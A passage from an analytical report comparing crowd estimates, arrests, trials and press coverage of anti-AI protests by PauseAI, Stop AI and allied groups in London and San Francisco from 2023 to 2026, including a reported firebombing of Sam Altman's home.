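| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind | First UK protest | 2 | Loubser: 2 |
| 21 October 2023 | Parliament Square | International day | No figure | No figure |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | About 40 (or 20) | The Oxford Scientist: "a small group" |
| May 2024 | London | International day | About 40 (or 20) | No figure |
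| 21 November 2024 | King Charles Street, Westminster | Summit in San Francisco | 10 sign-ups | No figure |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | International day | A low point | Valentine Jones: around 20 |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind | End of conference | About 75 (or 40); 128 sign-ups | Transformer: "just a few dozen" |

The commenter's list omits several protests. PauseAI dates four more in London to June and July 2023, none with a prominent crowd figure. The protest on 21 October 2023 also lacks one, although Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, repeated the group's description of it, before the event, as its "biggest protest yet". PauseAI used much the same phrase in June 2025. Both claims may have been true, but without crowd figures they show only that each protest was larger than earlier ones of unknown size.

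International protest days do not seem to have brought out more people in London. The two London protests on such days that have a head count drew about 40 and about 20 people, no more than the Bletchley Park protest and far fewer than the DeepMind protest in June 2025. That makes some sense, since a protest in Stockholm or New York does not add people to one in London.

### Does turnout follow the organising?

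Miller attributed the low point in February 2025 to having been busy and putting far less work into that protest than into others. He wrote that attendance always correlates strongly with the work that goes into organising. The June 2025 protest fits this pattern, since the organisers had arranged a conference, beds and a weekend of workshops around it.

The missing protest of November 2024, which someone else hosted, complicates this a little. PauseAI lists 10 sign-ups for it. People can come without registering, but if turnout was near 10, then February was the second weak protest in a row and not the "genuine anomaly" Miller called it. His explanation could still hold if nobody had put much work into the November protest either.

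It fits less well with another argument in his review, that progress in AI will itself be the main driver of PauseAI's growth. Miller started spending most of his time on the UK chapter in about June 2025, just when its protests got bigger. If turnout depends on how many hours organisers put in, then the jump from 20 to 75 in under five months mostly reflects that work, along with some people flying in, and gives little evidence that Londoners had become more worried. Both could matter, since organising determines how many people get asked and public worry may limit how many would come, but four rough data points are too few to separate the two effects.

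Miller also had a reason to prefer this account, since donors who believe that paid organising produces crowds are more likely to give. PauseAI UK was about to run out of money, and his review was partly an appeal to cover its running costs of about £100,000 a year.

### Why such small protests made the news

Coverage had little to do with size. The best comparison is between two London protests that Stewart helped to organise in the same week of May 2023, with nearly the same demand. Two people stood outside Google DeepMind, and one local newspaper wrote about them. In 2025 Foot recalled his paper as the only one to report the protest, though Kahn had given it a sentence. About six people stood outside Altman's talk, and both Fortune and The Verge described them. Four more protesters can't explain the extra coverage; the reporters had come to hear Altman, and the protesters were standing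 next to the queue for his talk, which filled a street.

The same thing happened elsewhere. Microsoft was hosting an event in Brussels when the five PauseAI members arrived. The Bletchley Park summit drew reporters from many countries, but high fences kept some of them out. Rowley could not get close and talked to the people outside instead. New Scientist also covered the Bletchley Park protest.

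The protesters' startling message helped them get coverage. One of the five in Brussels carried a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable", and Volpicelli presented the group as small but warning of great dangers. Such warnings were also already in the news. Kahn linked the six students' demand at Altman's talk to the open letter of March 2023, connecting their protest to a much larger argument. IEEE Spectrum similarly used the protest at Meta to introduce the dispute over whether companies should release their models' weights.

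Altman added to the attention that May when, after a speech to an Oxford University business society, he went out to the student protesters and ended up debating one of them, Business Insider reported, citing The Guardian. The publicity cost the organisers little. The protest at Meta, for example, cost about $2,000 to stage, not counting the organiser's salary or anyone else's time.

Most of the reporters who saw these protests in person were frank about how small they were: five, a half-dozen, a handful, around 20.

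## Arrest and court records: blockades and hunger strikes at AI company offices

Protests that end in arrests leave a record of names, dates and charges, which most rallies do not, but that record is poor evidence of how many people came because police rarely arrest everyone. For example, Common Dreams (2026) reported that students protested at OpenAI's new lobbying office near the White House on 10 August 2026. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, writes that more than 30 students occupied the building and that police arrested 13 of them, fewer than half, for unlawful entry.

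### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes the group as mostly a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Three members became co-defendants: founders Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

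The earlier blockades are harder to reconstruct. Stop AI announced its first sit-in for 21 October 2024, and members already faced charges from the 2024 protests when they returned to OpenAI the following February. Koch (2026) counts two arrests of Reichstadter on OpenAI's campus and a third for going back after a judge had told him to stay away.

Much more detail is available about the protest on 22 February 2025, partly because a KQED reporter was there. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and he and others sat down in front. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*, describes what happened next. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused,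 so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors have an interest in how such a story sounds, but the defendants readily admitted blocking the doors, so the main facts are not in dispute. Stop AI's best-documented blockade has named defendants and a court number that anyone can look up, but neither side seems to have published how many people sat down. KQED's reporter saw police detain "several people".

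It also took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have interrupted much work.

### The subpoena and the trial

The three defendants faced misdemeanour charges and said they were going to trial to publicise their cause rather than to prove their innocence. In early November 2025, while Sam Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, a member of their defence team served him with a subpoena to testify. Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out. On 21 November a judge left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

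Reichstadter was back in jail by then. He had announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, and police arrested him there on 4 December for allegedly violating the judge's order.

When the case reached a jury in 2026, Kaufmyn stood trial alone. Kirchner had disappeared. There seems to be no prominent account of what happened to the charges against Reichstadter, who spoke in Kaufmyn's support outside City Hall on the first day of the trial.

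Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Stop AI had said the trial would be the first in which a jury was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. The jurors heard expert testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, but convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the fear of superhuman AI had not persuaded the jurors that breaking the law was justified.

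That verdict is weak evidence about what the jurors thought of AI. They could have accepted everything Russell told them and still doubted that chaining the door of a closed office helped prevent extinction. The police had also offered the protesters a legal place to sit a few feet away, which makes it harder to argue that they had no alternative.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four offences: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said the judge then dismissed the first "because of first amendment issues". Khan's August coverage still listed all four offences, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) listed only the three that remained.

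The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could have received up to a year in jail. She had guessed she would get about 30 days, the sentence San Francisco gave pro-Palestine protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge, as David (2026) reported the same August in *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years*.

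Kaufmyn was at most the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI. Several outlets called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had been held without bond in the same county's jail eight months earlier.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter had already staged similar protests over other causes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes his two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the Miami-Dade mayor's offices in April 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

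In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and call for an end to AI development, but Amodei never replied. He ended the strike after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked much less of Demis Hassabis, who runs the company. They wanted the same conditional promise to pause that Trazzi's later marches demanded of several companies. Trazzi stopped after about a week on medical grounds, and Sheremet went on for about two weeks. Google DeepMind responded with a general statement about the benefits of AI and the company's commitment to safety, but did not make the promise.

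So there were three strikers, two companies and no concessions. The size of the demand made little difference.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI expelled Kirchner after an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). According to the group's public statement, reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. The group also blocked his access to its funds and told police it was worried about the danger to AI developers.

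Members last heard from him on the evening of 20 November 2025. The next day he missed a court hearing over the blockades, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and members found his home unlocked and empty. They then alerted security staff at the main American AI companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside.

Kirchner's intentions are still unknown. Callers told police that day that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. But Stop AI said in a statement that it knew of no specific threat and, when last in touch with him, didn't believe he had a weapon or any means of getting one. No attack followed. Kirchner posted that he no longer belonged to Stop AI, but he has not publicly explained the rest, and at the start of Kaufmyn's trial nobody in the group had seen him since. Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked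 him to get in touch.

Stop AI's account makes the group look responsible, so some caution is reasonable. Still, the group warned the police and the companies about a missing founder, even though protecting its reputation would have been a good reason to keep quiet.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious violence that reporters have linked to the movement took place on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home at about 3:40 a.m. and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that day. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), he had hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found kerosene, incendiary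 devices and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

These are allegations, and Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated. The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

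In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. The report does not connect her to a protest group.

Moreno-Gama's known links to the movement are online. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. He had no role in the group and attended no events. One of his posts, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). PauseAI banned him after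 the attack. It admitted that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as was routine after a ban, before colleagues realised investigators might need them.

Stop AI gave a similar account. It said Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

Both groups condemned the attack. Stop AI added that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, but Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as "currently affiliated" with the group when he spoke at its press conference for Kaufmyn's trial. The group is so loosely organised that it may not be possible to say definitively who belongs to it.

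### Coverage compared with participants

Kaufmyn's case allows an unusually clean comparison of press coverage, because the defendant, cause and city stayed the same while the risk changed. On the first day of her trial, about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that answered the press release. When Kaufmyn went to jail alone in August, the Guardian reported it, as did ynet and Al Bawaba in the Middle East. She also spoke from jail on the national American news programme Democracy Now!, in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

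| Action | People | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the subpoena on Altman, November 2025 | 1 | National headlines |
| Press conference on the first day of the trial, 2026 | About 20 | Gazetteer SF only |
| Kaufmyn's time in jail, August 2026 | 1 | The Guardian, Democracy Now!, ynet, Al Bawaba and others |

The table lists known coverage and is not a systematic count of articles, but one outlet against at least four, with a twentieth of the people, is a large difference. Kaufmyn said the press conference was poorly attended because the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear, which left little time to tell anyone.

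Some of the later attention came from circumstances that protesters can't easily repeat. The headlines emphasized that the person jailed was the first. The subpoena made news because Altman was served on stage. August was also a busy month for AI in American politics, with Senator Bernie Sanders calling on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development.

### Do risky protests help the movement?

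The argument for blockades and hunger strikes is that taking a personal risk, such as going to jail, makes a protest newsworthy and shows that the protester's fear is sincere. Kaufmyn told KQED that she expected a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that.

More moderate campaigners can also benefit, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. The Democracy Now! broadcast is a small example. Kaufmyn's recorded message takes up a little over 200 words of the transcript. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, then spoke for more than 1,000 words, arguing for a legal ban on superintelligence and asking viewers to contact their representatives. The programme might not have invited him that day without a prisoner's message to open the item.

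But media coverage doesn't always include the protesters' main message. Kaufmyn said on air that AI "may kill all of us", but the programme's written introduction quoted her on surveillance, jobs, suicides and mass shootings instead. Someone who read only the introduction would not have learned that she was in jail for protesting over the risk of human extinction.

Public visibility does not force a company to act. OpenAI gave KQED no comment, and Amodei ignored a man who spent a month on hunger strike outside his office. Pi and colleagues found that visibility was one of several factors in the outcome of disputes over AI, along with the costs to the institution and whether anyone could enforce a change, and that several of these had to be present together. Stop AI had visibility but little else. Kaufmyn said the group had begun to turn from the companies to City Hall, because legislators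 were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

Publicity from the trial didn't obviously bring in recruits either. Gazetteer SF counted about 20 people at the press conference before the trial and about 20 after the sentencing. Both figures are eyewitness estimates from before the jailing, so turnout at Stop AI's march on 14 November 2026 is better evidence of any effect the jailing had.

Critics think such groups do damage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She said the OpenAI lockdown had been a warning sign. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on protest groups simply for existing. He warned that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and,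 at the fringes, more extreme behaviour. PauseAI similarly argues that without organised, peaceful groups, frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint.

Weiss-Blatt's argument is about rhetoric, and it applies to law-abiding groups as much as to Stop AI. Moreno-Gama is not known to have joined a blockade, and he posted on PauseAI's server as well as Stop AI's forum, so his case provides little evidence about whether blockades lead to violence. Kirchner's case provides more, since he led sit-ins and then reportedly lost faith in nonviolence, but he is one man, and what he did after leaving the group is unknown.

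The damage by association is easier to show. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said she had expelled Stop AI's founders from her group because they wanted to break the law. She was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened, and she faced questions about it when she landed. Three months later, a Wall Street Journal article on anti-AI activists used Kirchner to introduce the wider movement, judging by the extract in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*.

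There is fairly good evidence that personal risk brings coverage, but the evidence on whether that coverage wins or loses support is mostly anecdotal. Nobody seems to have polled public opinion before and after a blockade, a hunger strike or the attack.

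## Conflicting estimates of one march: London, 28 February 2026

A peaceful march produces no charge sheets, so estimates of its size depend on people who were there and recorded a number. At least ten people or groups did so for the coalition march through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026. Their estimates range from 100 people, at the opening rally, to "thousands".

### The march

Five groups, mainly PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, called the march, named March Against the Machines. Assemble campaigns for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and decide on policy. Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on big technology companies to fund mental health programmes, according to Real Media's *pull the plug*, and Blaksox works for global equity for Africa and the Global South. Transformer identified the founders of Pull the Plug as Harry Atkinson,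 a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped found Extinction Rebellion.

The two main groups, PauseAI and Pull The Plug, made different demands of different people. On its event page, PauseAI asked the chief executive of every AI company to publicly support a conditional pause, much like the one Stop the AI Race demanded in San Francisco three weeks later. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as already persuaded, so among the top three companies only the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic remained. On a separate sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Two days after the march, the coalition proposed both a global pause and the assemblies to the government, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026)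 reported.

The march began outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. The fullest description of the route is in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), by a Spectator columnist who joined the march and mocked it. Evans describes people sauntering down a bus lane towards King's Cross with a number 73 bus crawling behind them, then halting three lanes of traffic near Euston Road and turning into York Way. They stopped at the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, but not at Anthropic, and finished at a church in Bloomsbury. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, which one marcher, sayyesdono, called "a bit daft" in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*.

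Speakers at every stop covered very different subjects. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and, Transformer noted, hardly touched on AI. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at York, said that 140 planned data centres would need 50 gigawatts of electricity, while demand across the whole country had peaked at 45 on the coldest day that February. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons. Outside DeepMind, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

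The day ended with hot food and an assembly in the church hall, where small groups discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. At one table of six, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Those at another table reported that the only thing they all agreed on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

### The figures side by side

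Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer from the group's media team who had walked near the front, put the turnout at "thousands". Later that month, Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, sent a mailing list a description of a much smaller march, headed "XR UK". If that heading is accurate, people in the same organisation published figures that differ by a factor of more than six.

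| Source | Date in 2026 | Figure | What it covers | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, press release | 28 February | More than 300 | People who marched | Co-organiser |
| Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK | June | About 300 | Peak attendance | Co-organiser, raising funds |
| Pull the Plug, via Transformer | March | 500 | Whole day, including the assembly | Co-organiser |
| Transformer | March | 300 | Peak attendance | Reporter at the march |
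| MIT Technology Review | Early March | A couple of hundred | Not specified | Reporter at the march |
| Real Media | Early March | Around a couple of hundred | People who visited the offices | Sympathetic outlet |
| A first-time marcher | After the march | About 300, with an 80% range of 200 to 500 | People who "showed up" | Wanted a pause |
| sayyesdono | 28 February | A few hundred | Turnout | Critical of the speakers |
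| Evans | 18 April | 100 | Opening rally | Hostile columnist |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | 8 March | Thousands | People who marched | Allied group |
| Salleh, text headed "XR UK" | 27 March | Nearly 300 | People outside OpenAI | Allied group |

None of these is an independent estimate, and nobody explained how they reached their number. The Metropolitan Police do not seem to have published a figure, although PauseAI had said it would liaise with them about the march. The first-time marcher gave a range, with an 80% chance that the true number was inside it.

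All the 300s in the table may come from only one or two separate estimates, so 300 being the most common figure doesn't make it the most accurate. PauseAI published its figure on the day, and later writers could have read it. Transformer gave "an estimated 300" without saying who made the estimate. The first-time marcher is a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director and showed her the write-up before publishing it. The two reports of a couple of hundred could also have a common origin, since MIT Technology Review's article was one of the more prominent on the march.

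### Why the estimates differ

Miller's explanation, given in June in reply to questions about his fundraising review, is that a moving crowd is very hard to count and that people arrive and leave at different times. The 300 was roughly a peak, like the chapter's other figures, but this march had become too big for anyone there to see everyone at once. He called the 300 "itself highly uncertain".

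Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from the layout of the street. In a bus lane three metres wide, 300 marchers would stretch for 100 metres at one person per square metre, or 200 metres at half that density. A column that long bends round corners, so anyone judging the number by eye would have had to guess how many people were out of sight. Marchers had a similar problem. One person who had started a chant about extinction near the front learned afterwards that the first-time marcher hadn't noticed it.

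It is also unclear who counts as a marcher. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer describes a lawyer in his thirties who saw the crowd passing, walked beside the stewards and talked about his job for a while before they parted. A generous count of everyone who joined at any point would include him, and a count of the crowd at its peak might too if he was there at the time, but an organiser counting supporters should leave him out.

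Pull the Plug and PauseAI were probably measuring different things when they estimated 500 and 300 people, because Transformer reported the 500 as a total for the entire day. Miller cited the 500 as a competing estimate to show that PauseAI was being "reasonably conservative", but if both figures are correct, a peak of 300 is no more conservative than a cumulative total of 500.

Both estimates can be correct if 300 was the peak and 500 the total, but then at least 200 people must have been absent when the crowd was largest. The assembly accounts for few of them. It had a dozen or so tables, so about 70 people took part if six sat at each, which agrees with the "dozens" that Real Media reported. Most of them had presumably marched, but even if none had, another 130 people would have had to join the march late or leave early. That much turnover is possible, because Pull The Plug had advertised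 a four-hour event with several stops near a major railway station. It seems rather high, though, for a cold day on which the organisers had promised lunch to anyone who stayed to the end.

The estimates of a couple of hundred people and of 300 are easier to reconcile. They differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas even careful counts of a standing crowd would need to differ by a factor of two to be suspicious, and these estimates came from glances at a moving crowd. A reporter at one of the quieter stops could easily have seen 200 people on a day when the crowd peaked at 300.

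The two figures for the start of the march agree less closely. Evans reported seeing 100 people on Pentonville Road, while the text that Salleh circulated gives nearly 300. People may still have been arriving when Evans looked. He was also writing seven weeks later, in a humorous column that portrayed the march as small and miserable, and a round figure of 100 suited that portrayal.

Nearly all of the figures would be roughly right if about 200 to 300 people were present at the peak and 300 to 500 took part at some point. The first-time marcher's range covers the same numbers. The evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

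### Why "thousands" is wrong

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, which is nearly seven times PauseAI's figure and four times Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day. The difference between peak and cumulative attendance can't explain the gap, because the 500 is already cumulative.

The organisers had a strong incentive to publish the largest number they could defend. If 2,000 people had come, both groups would have left most of the marchers out of their counts, and PauseAI would have done so in a press release about the march's size. In the same bus lane, at the same density as before, 2,000 people would have formed a column about 670 metres long. Pull the Plug had also invited all the marchers to eat and talk in one church, which suggests it was not expecting thousands.

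The volunteer probably wasn't trying to estimate the size of the crowd. The word comes in the first sentence of a personal essay about why people were marching, and someone at the front of a march can't easily see how long it is. Extinction Rebellion also had some stake in the event, through Lurken and because the essay ends by inviting readers to another march a few weeks later. But if the text that gave "nearly 300" was also Extinction Rebellion's, the organisation probably wasn't trying to exaggerate.

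### How "up to 500" spread

The earliest known use of the 500 figure is in Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), dated 3 March, three days after the march. It begins with "up to 500 protesters" and gives no source. The figure probably came from Pull the Plug, the only organiser known to have used it, although it may have reached the website through a reporter or a social media post.

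The phrase "up to 500" is defensible if Pull the Plug's figure for the whole day was right, because the march could not have had more people than that at any moment. But the Intelligibberish headline omits "up to", and by the end the article states as fact that there were "five hundred people marching through London". That wording also leaves out the indoor assembly, so it presents a total for both events as the number of people in the street.

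Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) was published on 5 March. It gives the size of the crowd as "up to 500" in the summary, "~500" in a list of key figures, and 500 without qualification in the title and conclusion. The article quotes Miller and Fournes from their interviews with MIT Technology Review, whose reporter had put the crowd at a couple of hundred. The writer had evidently seen this lower eyewitness estimate but used the higher number.

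Both websites then used the figure of 500 to show how fast the movement was growing. Intelligibberish compared it with the five people outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023, a hundredfold increase. The increase is sixtyfold with PauseAI's own figure and fortyfold with the reporters'. The Brussels figure was a head count of people standing in one place, so a fair comparison would use the peak attendance in London rather than everyone who passed through during the afternoon. Intelligibberish also quoted Harry Atkinson as "a filmmaker at the march", without mentioning that someone of that name, with a background in film, had co-founded one of the groups that organised it.

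Not every report used the larger number. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* put attendance at a few hundred, which is vaguer than 500 but better summarizes what people saw.

### Whose crowd was it?

Miller wrote in his review that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were "represented in equal numbers", or 150 people each if 300 came. Another attendee guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, which would make PauseAI's share about 75 of 300.

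The guess was based partly on sign-ups, which is a reason to doubt it. PauseAI's page had 92 registrations in early February and eventually reached 227, according to a commenter on Miller's review. Pull the Plug had its own form, so the 227 didn't include its sign-ups. Miller, who was in a better position to know, said PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. Anyone who remembered the page at 92 and then saw a crowd of about 300 would have concluded that PauseAI had brought less than a third of the crowd.

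If the 227 turned up at the same rate as for the protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, which was probably 59%, about 133 of them would have marched, close to half of 300. The less likely rate for that protest, 31%, would give about 71, which almost exactly matches the three-to-one split. An equal split is therefore more likely, but this estimate depends on the uncertain turnout rate for the earlier protest and leaves out anyone who came with a friend and never registered.

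The first-time marcher thought that about half of the placards carried messages in the style of PauseAI, a third were Pull the Plug's and the rest were individual efforts. But organisers had been handing out placards, including to the marcher, so these proportions partly reflect how many placards each group had brought.

Attendees' accounts of the speeches are no more reliable than the crowd estimates. Two people who heard the same speeches each noticed the part they disliked. The first-time marcher, who wanted a pause, felt the day was mostly a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, with a few references to extinction. sayyesdono, who thinks talk of extinction is often nonsensical, complained of "doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from the speakers and organisers.

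A bigger difficulty is that the two groups' supporters overlap. The mother of one marcher's partner had been involved with Extinction Rebellion for some time and had also been to earlier PauseAI protests. Miller said that many people were there for both organisations, so 150 was "a bit of an underestimate" for PauseAI. If, to take an invented figure, a quarter of the crowd had come for both and the rest had divided equally, five-eighths of the marchers would have been there at least partly for PauseAI, compared with half if there had been no overlap.

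| Assumption about the crowd | 200 marchers | 300 marchers | 500 marchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to one for Pull the Plug | 50 for a pause | 75 | 125 |
| Equal split, no overlap | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| A quarter there for both, the rest split equally | 125 | About 190 | About 310 |

Uncertainty about the split and uncertainty about the total each change the estimate of how many people marched with PauseAI by a factor of about 2.5, and together they allow anything from 50 people to 310. In a crowd of 300, the three-to-one guess would mean that no more people marched with PauseAI than probably stood outside DeepMind eight months earlier, while an equal split would mean that the number had doubled.

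All of this assumes that people who came with PauseAI wanted a pause and that the others didn't, which is only roughly true. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer would be counted on Pull the Plug's side, yet wrote of the marchers, "We were asking for a pause." The volunteer meant time for the public to decide what should be built, which differs from the treaty on frontier training that PauseAI wants. On PauseAI's side, several people told Transformer that AI was mostly put to frivolous uses, and one musician suggested licensing it for legitimate purposes only. That would restrict products already on sale, while a pause on frontier models would not.

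Nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers about why they came. The share who wanted a pause could have been estimated by interviewing 100 marchers chosen at random, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or 15 people in a crowd of 300.

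## Reporters' figures for the San Francisco marches of 2026

Stop the AI Race held three marches in San Francisco in 2026, on 21 March, 11 July and 17 September. The earlier London march had produced many rival crowd figures, but anyone who read about a San Francisco march probably saw a single figure in a news report, often with no source. Nobody seems to have published a count of any of the three along with a method, although a reporter could easily have counted the September crowd person by person.

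### 21 March: "nearly 200"

The best-known figure for the first march came from its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, who posted on X on 22 March that he had organised "the biggest AI Safety protest in US History" and that "nearly 200 people" had marched from Anthropic to OpenAI to xAI. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) embeds the post but also states "nearly 200" as fact in its own text. Dada's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) uses the same words without a source, so readers cannot tell that the figure came from the organiser.

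Campbell, of the local television station ABC7, described a smaller crowd of "dozens of protesters" outside Anthropic. This is at best an eyewitness estimate, and it covers only the first stop. Stop The AI Race had scheduled the gathering at Anthropic for noon, speeches for 1:00 and the departure for OpenAI for 1:30. A camera crew that filmed early would have missed anyone who came for the speeches or joined along the route, so there could have been dozens of people at Anthropic and nearly 200 over the whole afternoon.

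Trazzi did not explain his figure, but it may have come from Stop The AI Race's event page. The page listed 38 people as going at some point before the march and "189 Went" afterwards. Most people would call 189 nearly 200. As with PauseAI's June 2025 protest in London, "went" here means registered, so if Trazzi used the page, he was reporting sign-ups. PauseAI UK's turnout rate in June 2025 was probably 59%, and at that rate 189 sign-ups would mean about 110 marchers. At the less likely rate of 31%, they would mean about 60.

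Both results may be too low, because the organisers also took anonymous registrations on a second website, Partiful, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT joined the march, some presumably without registering anywhere. Trazzi may also have counted heads and arrived at a similar number by coincidence. The evidence is consistent with a total of between 100 and 200 people, but doesn't narrow it further.

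Trazzi's claim of a record is plausible even at the bottom of that range, because earlier American protests for a pause had drawn a dozen people, or "dozens". But the claim depends on counting only "AI Safety" protests. Platformer reported that 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capital against data centres a month earlier.

The figure changed as other websites repeated the story. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) kept ABC7's "dozens", in a sentence so close to Campbell's that it was probably a rewrite. Mudgal (2026), in *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US*, summarised the Republic World story for a news app and linked to it, but changed "dozens" to "hundreds". Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules, that change would make the recorded crowd about eight times as large. Mudgal may have seen the organiser's figure elsewhere and rounded it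 up, which would be only a slight exaggeration, but the linked article doesn't support "hundreds".

*Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026) contains a more misleading error. It puts the crowd at about 200 and credits its account to ABC7, which gave no such number. The figure came from an organiser, but the credit makes it look like ABC7's own reporting.

### 11 July: "hundreds", "low hundreds" and 400

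The July march went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Google DeepMind. Two people who were there published estimates, both made by eye. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds of people" that evening in *Photos*, a picture story for the local news site Mission Local. Sloan, who marched because he supported the demand, called it "a big crowd", in "the low hundreds".

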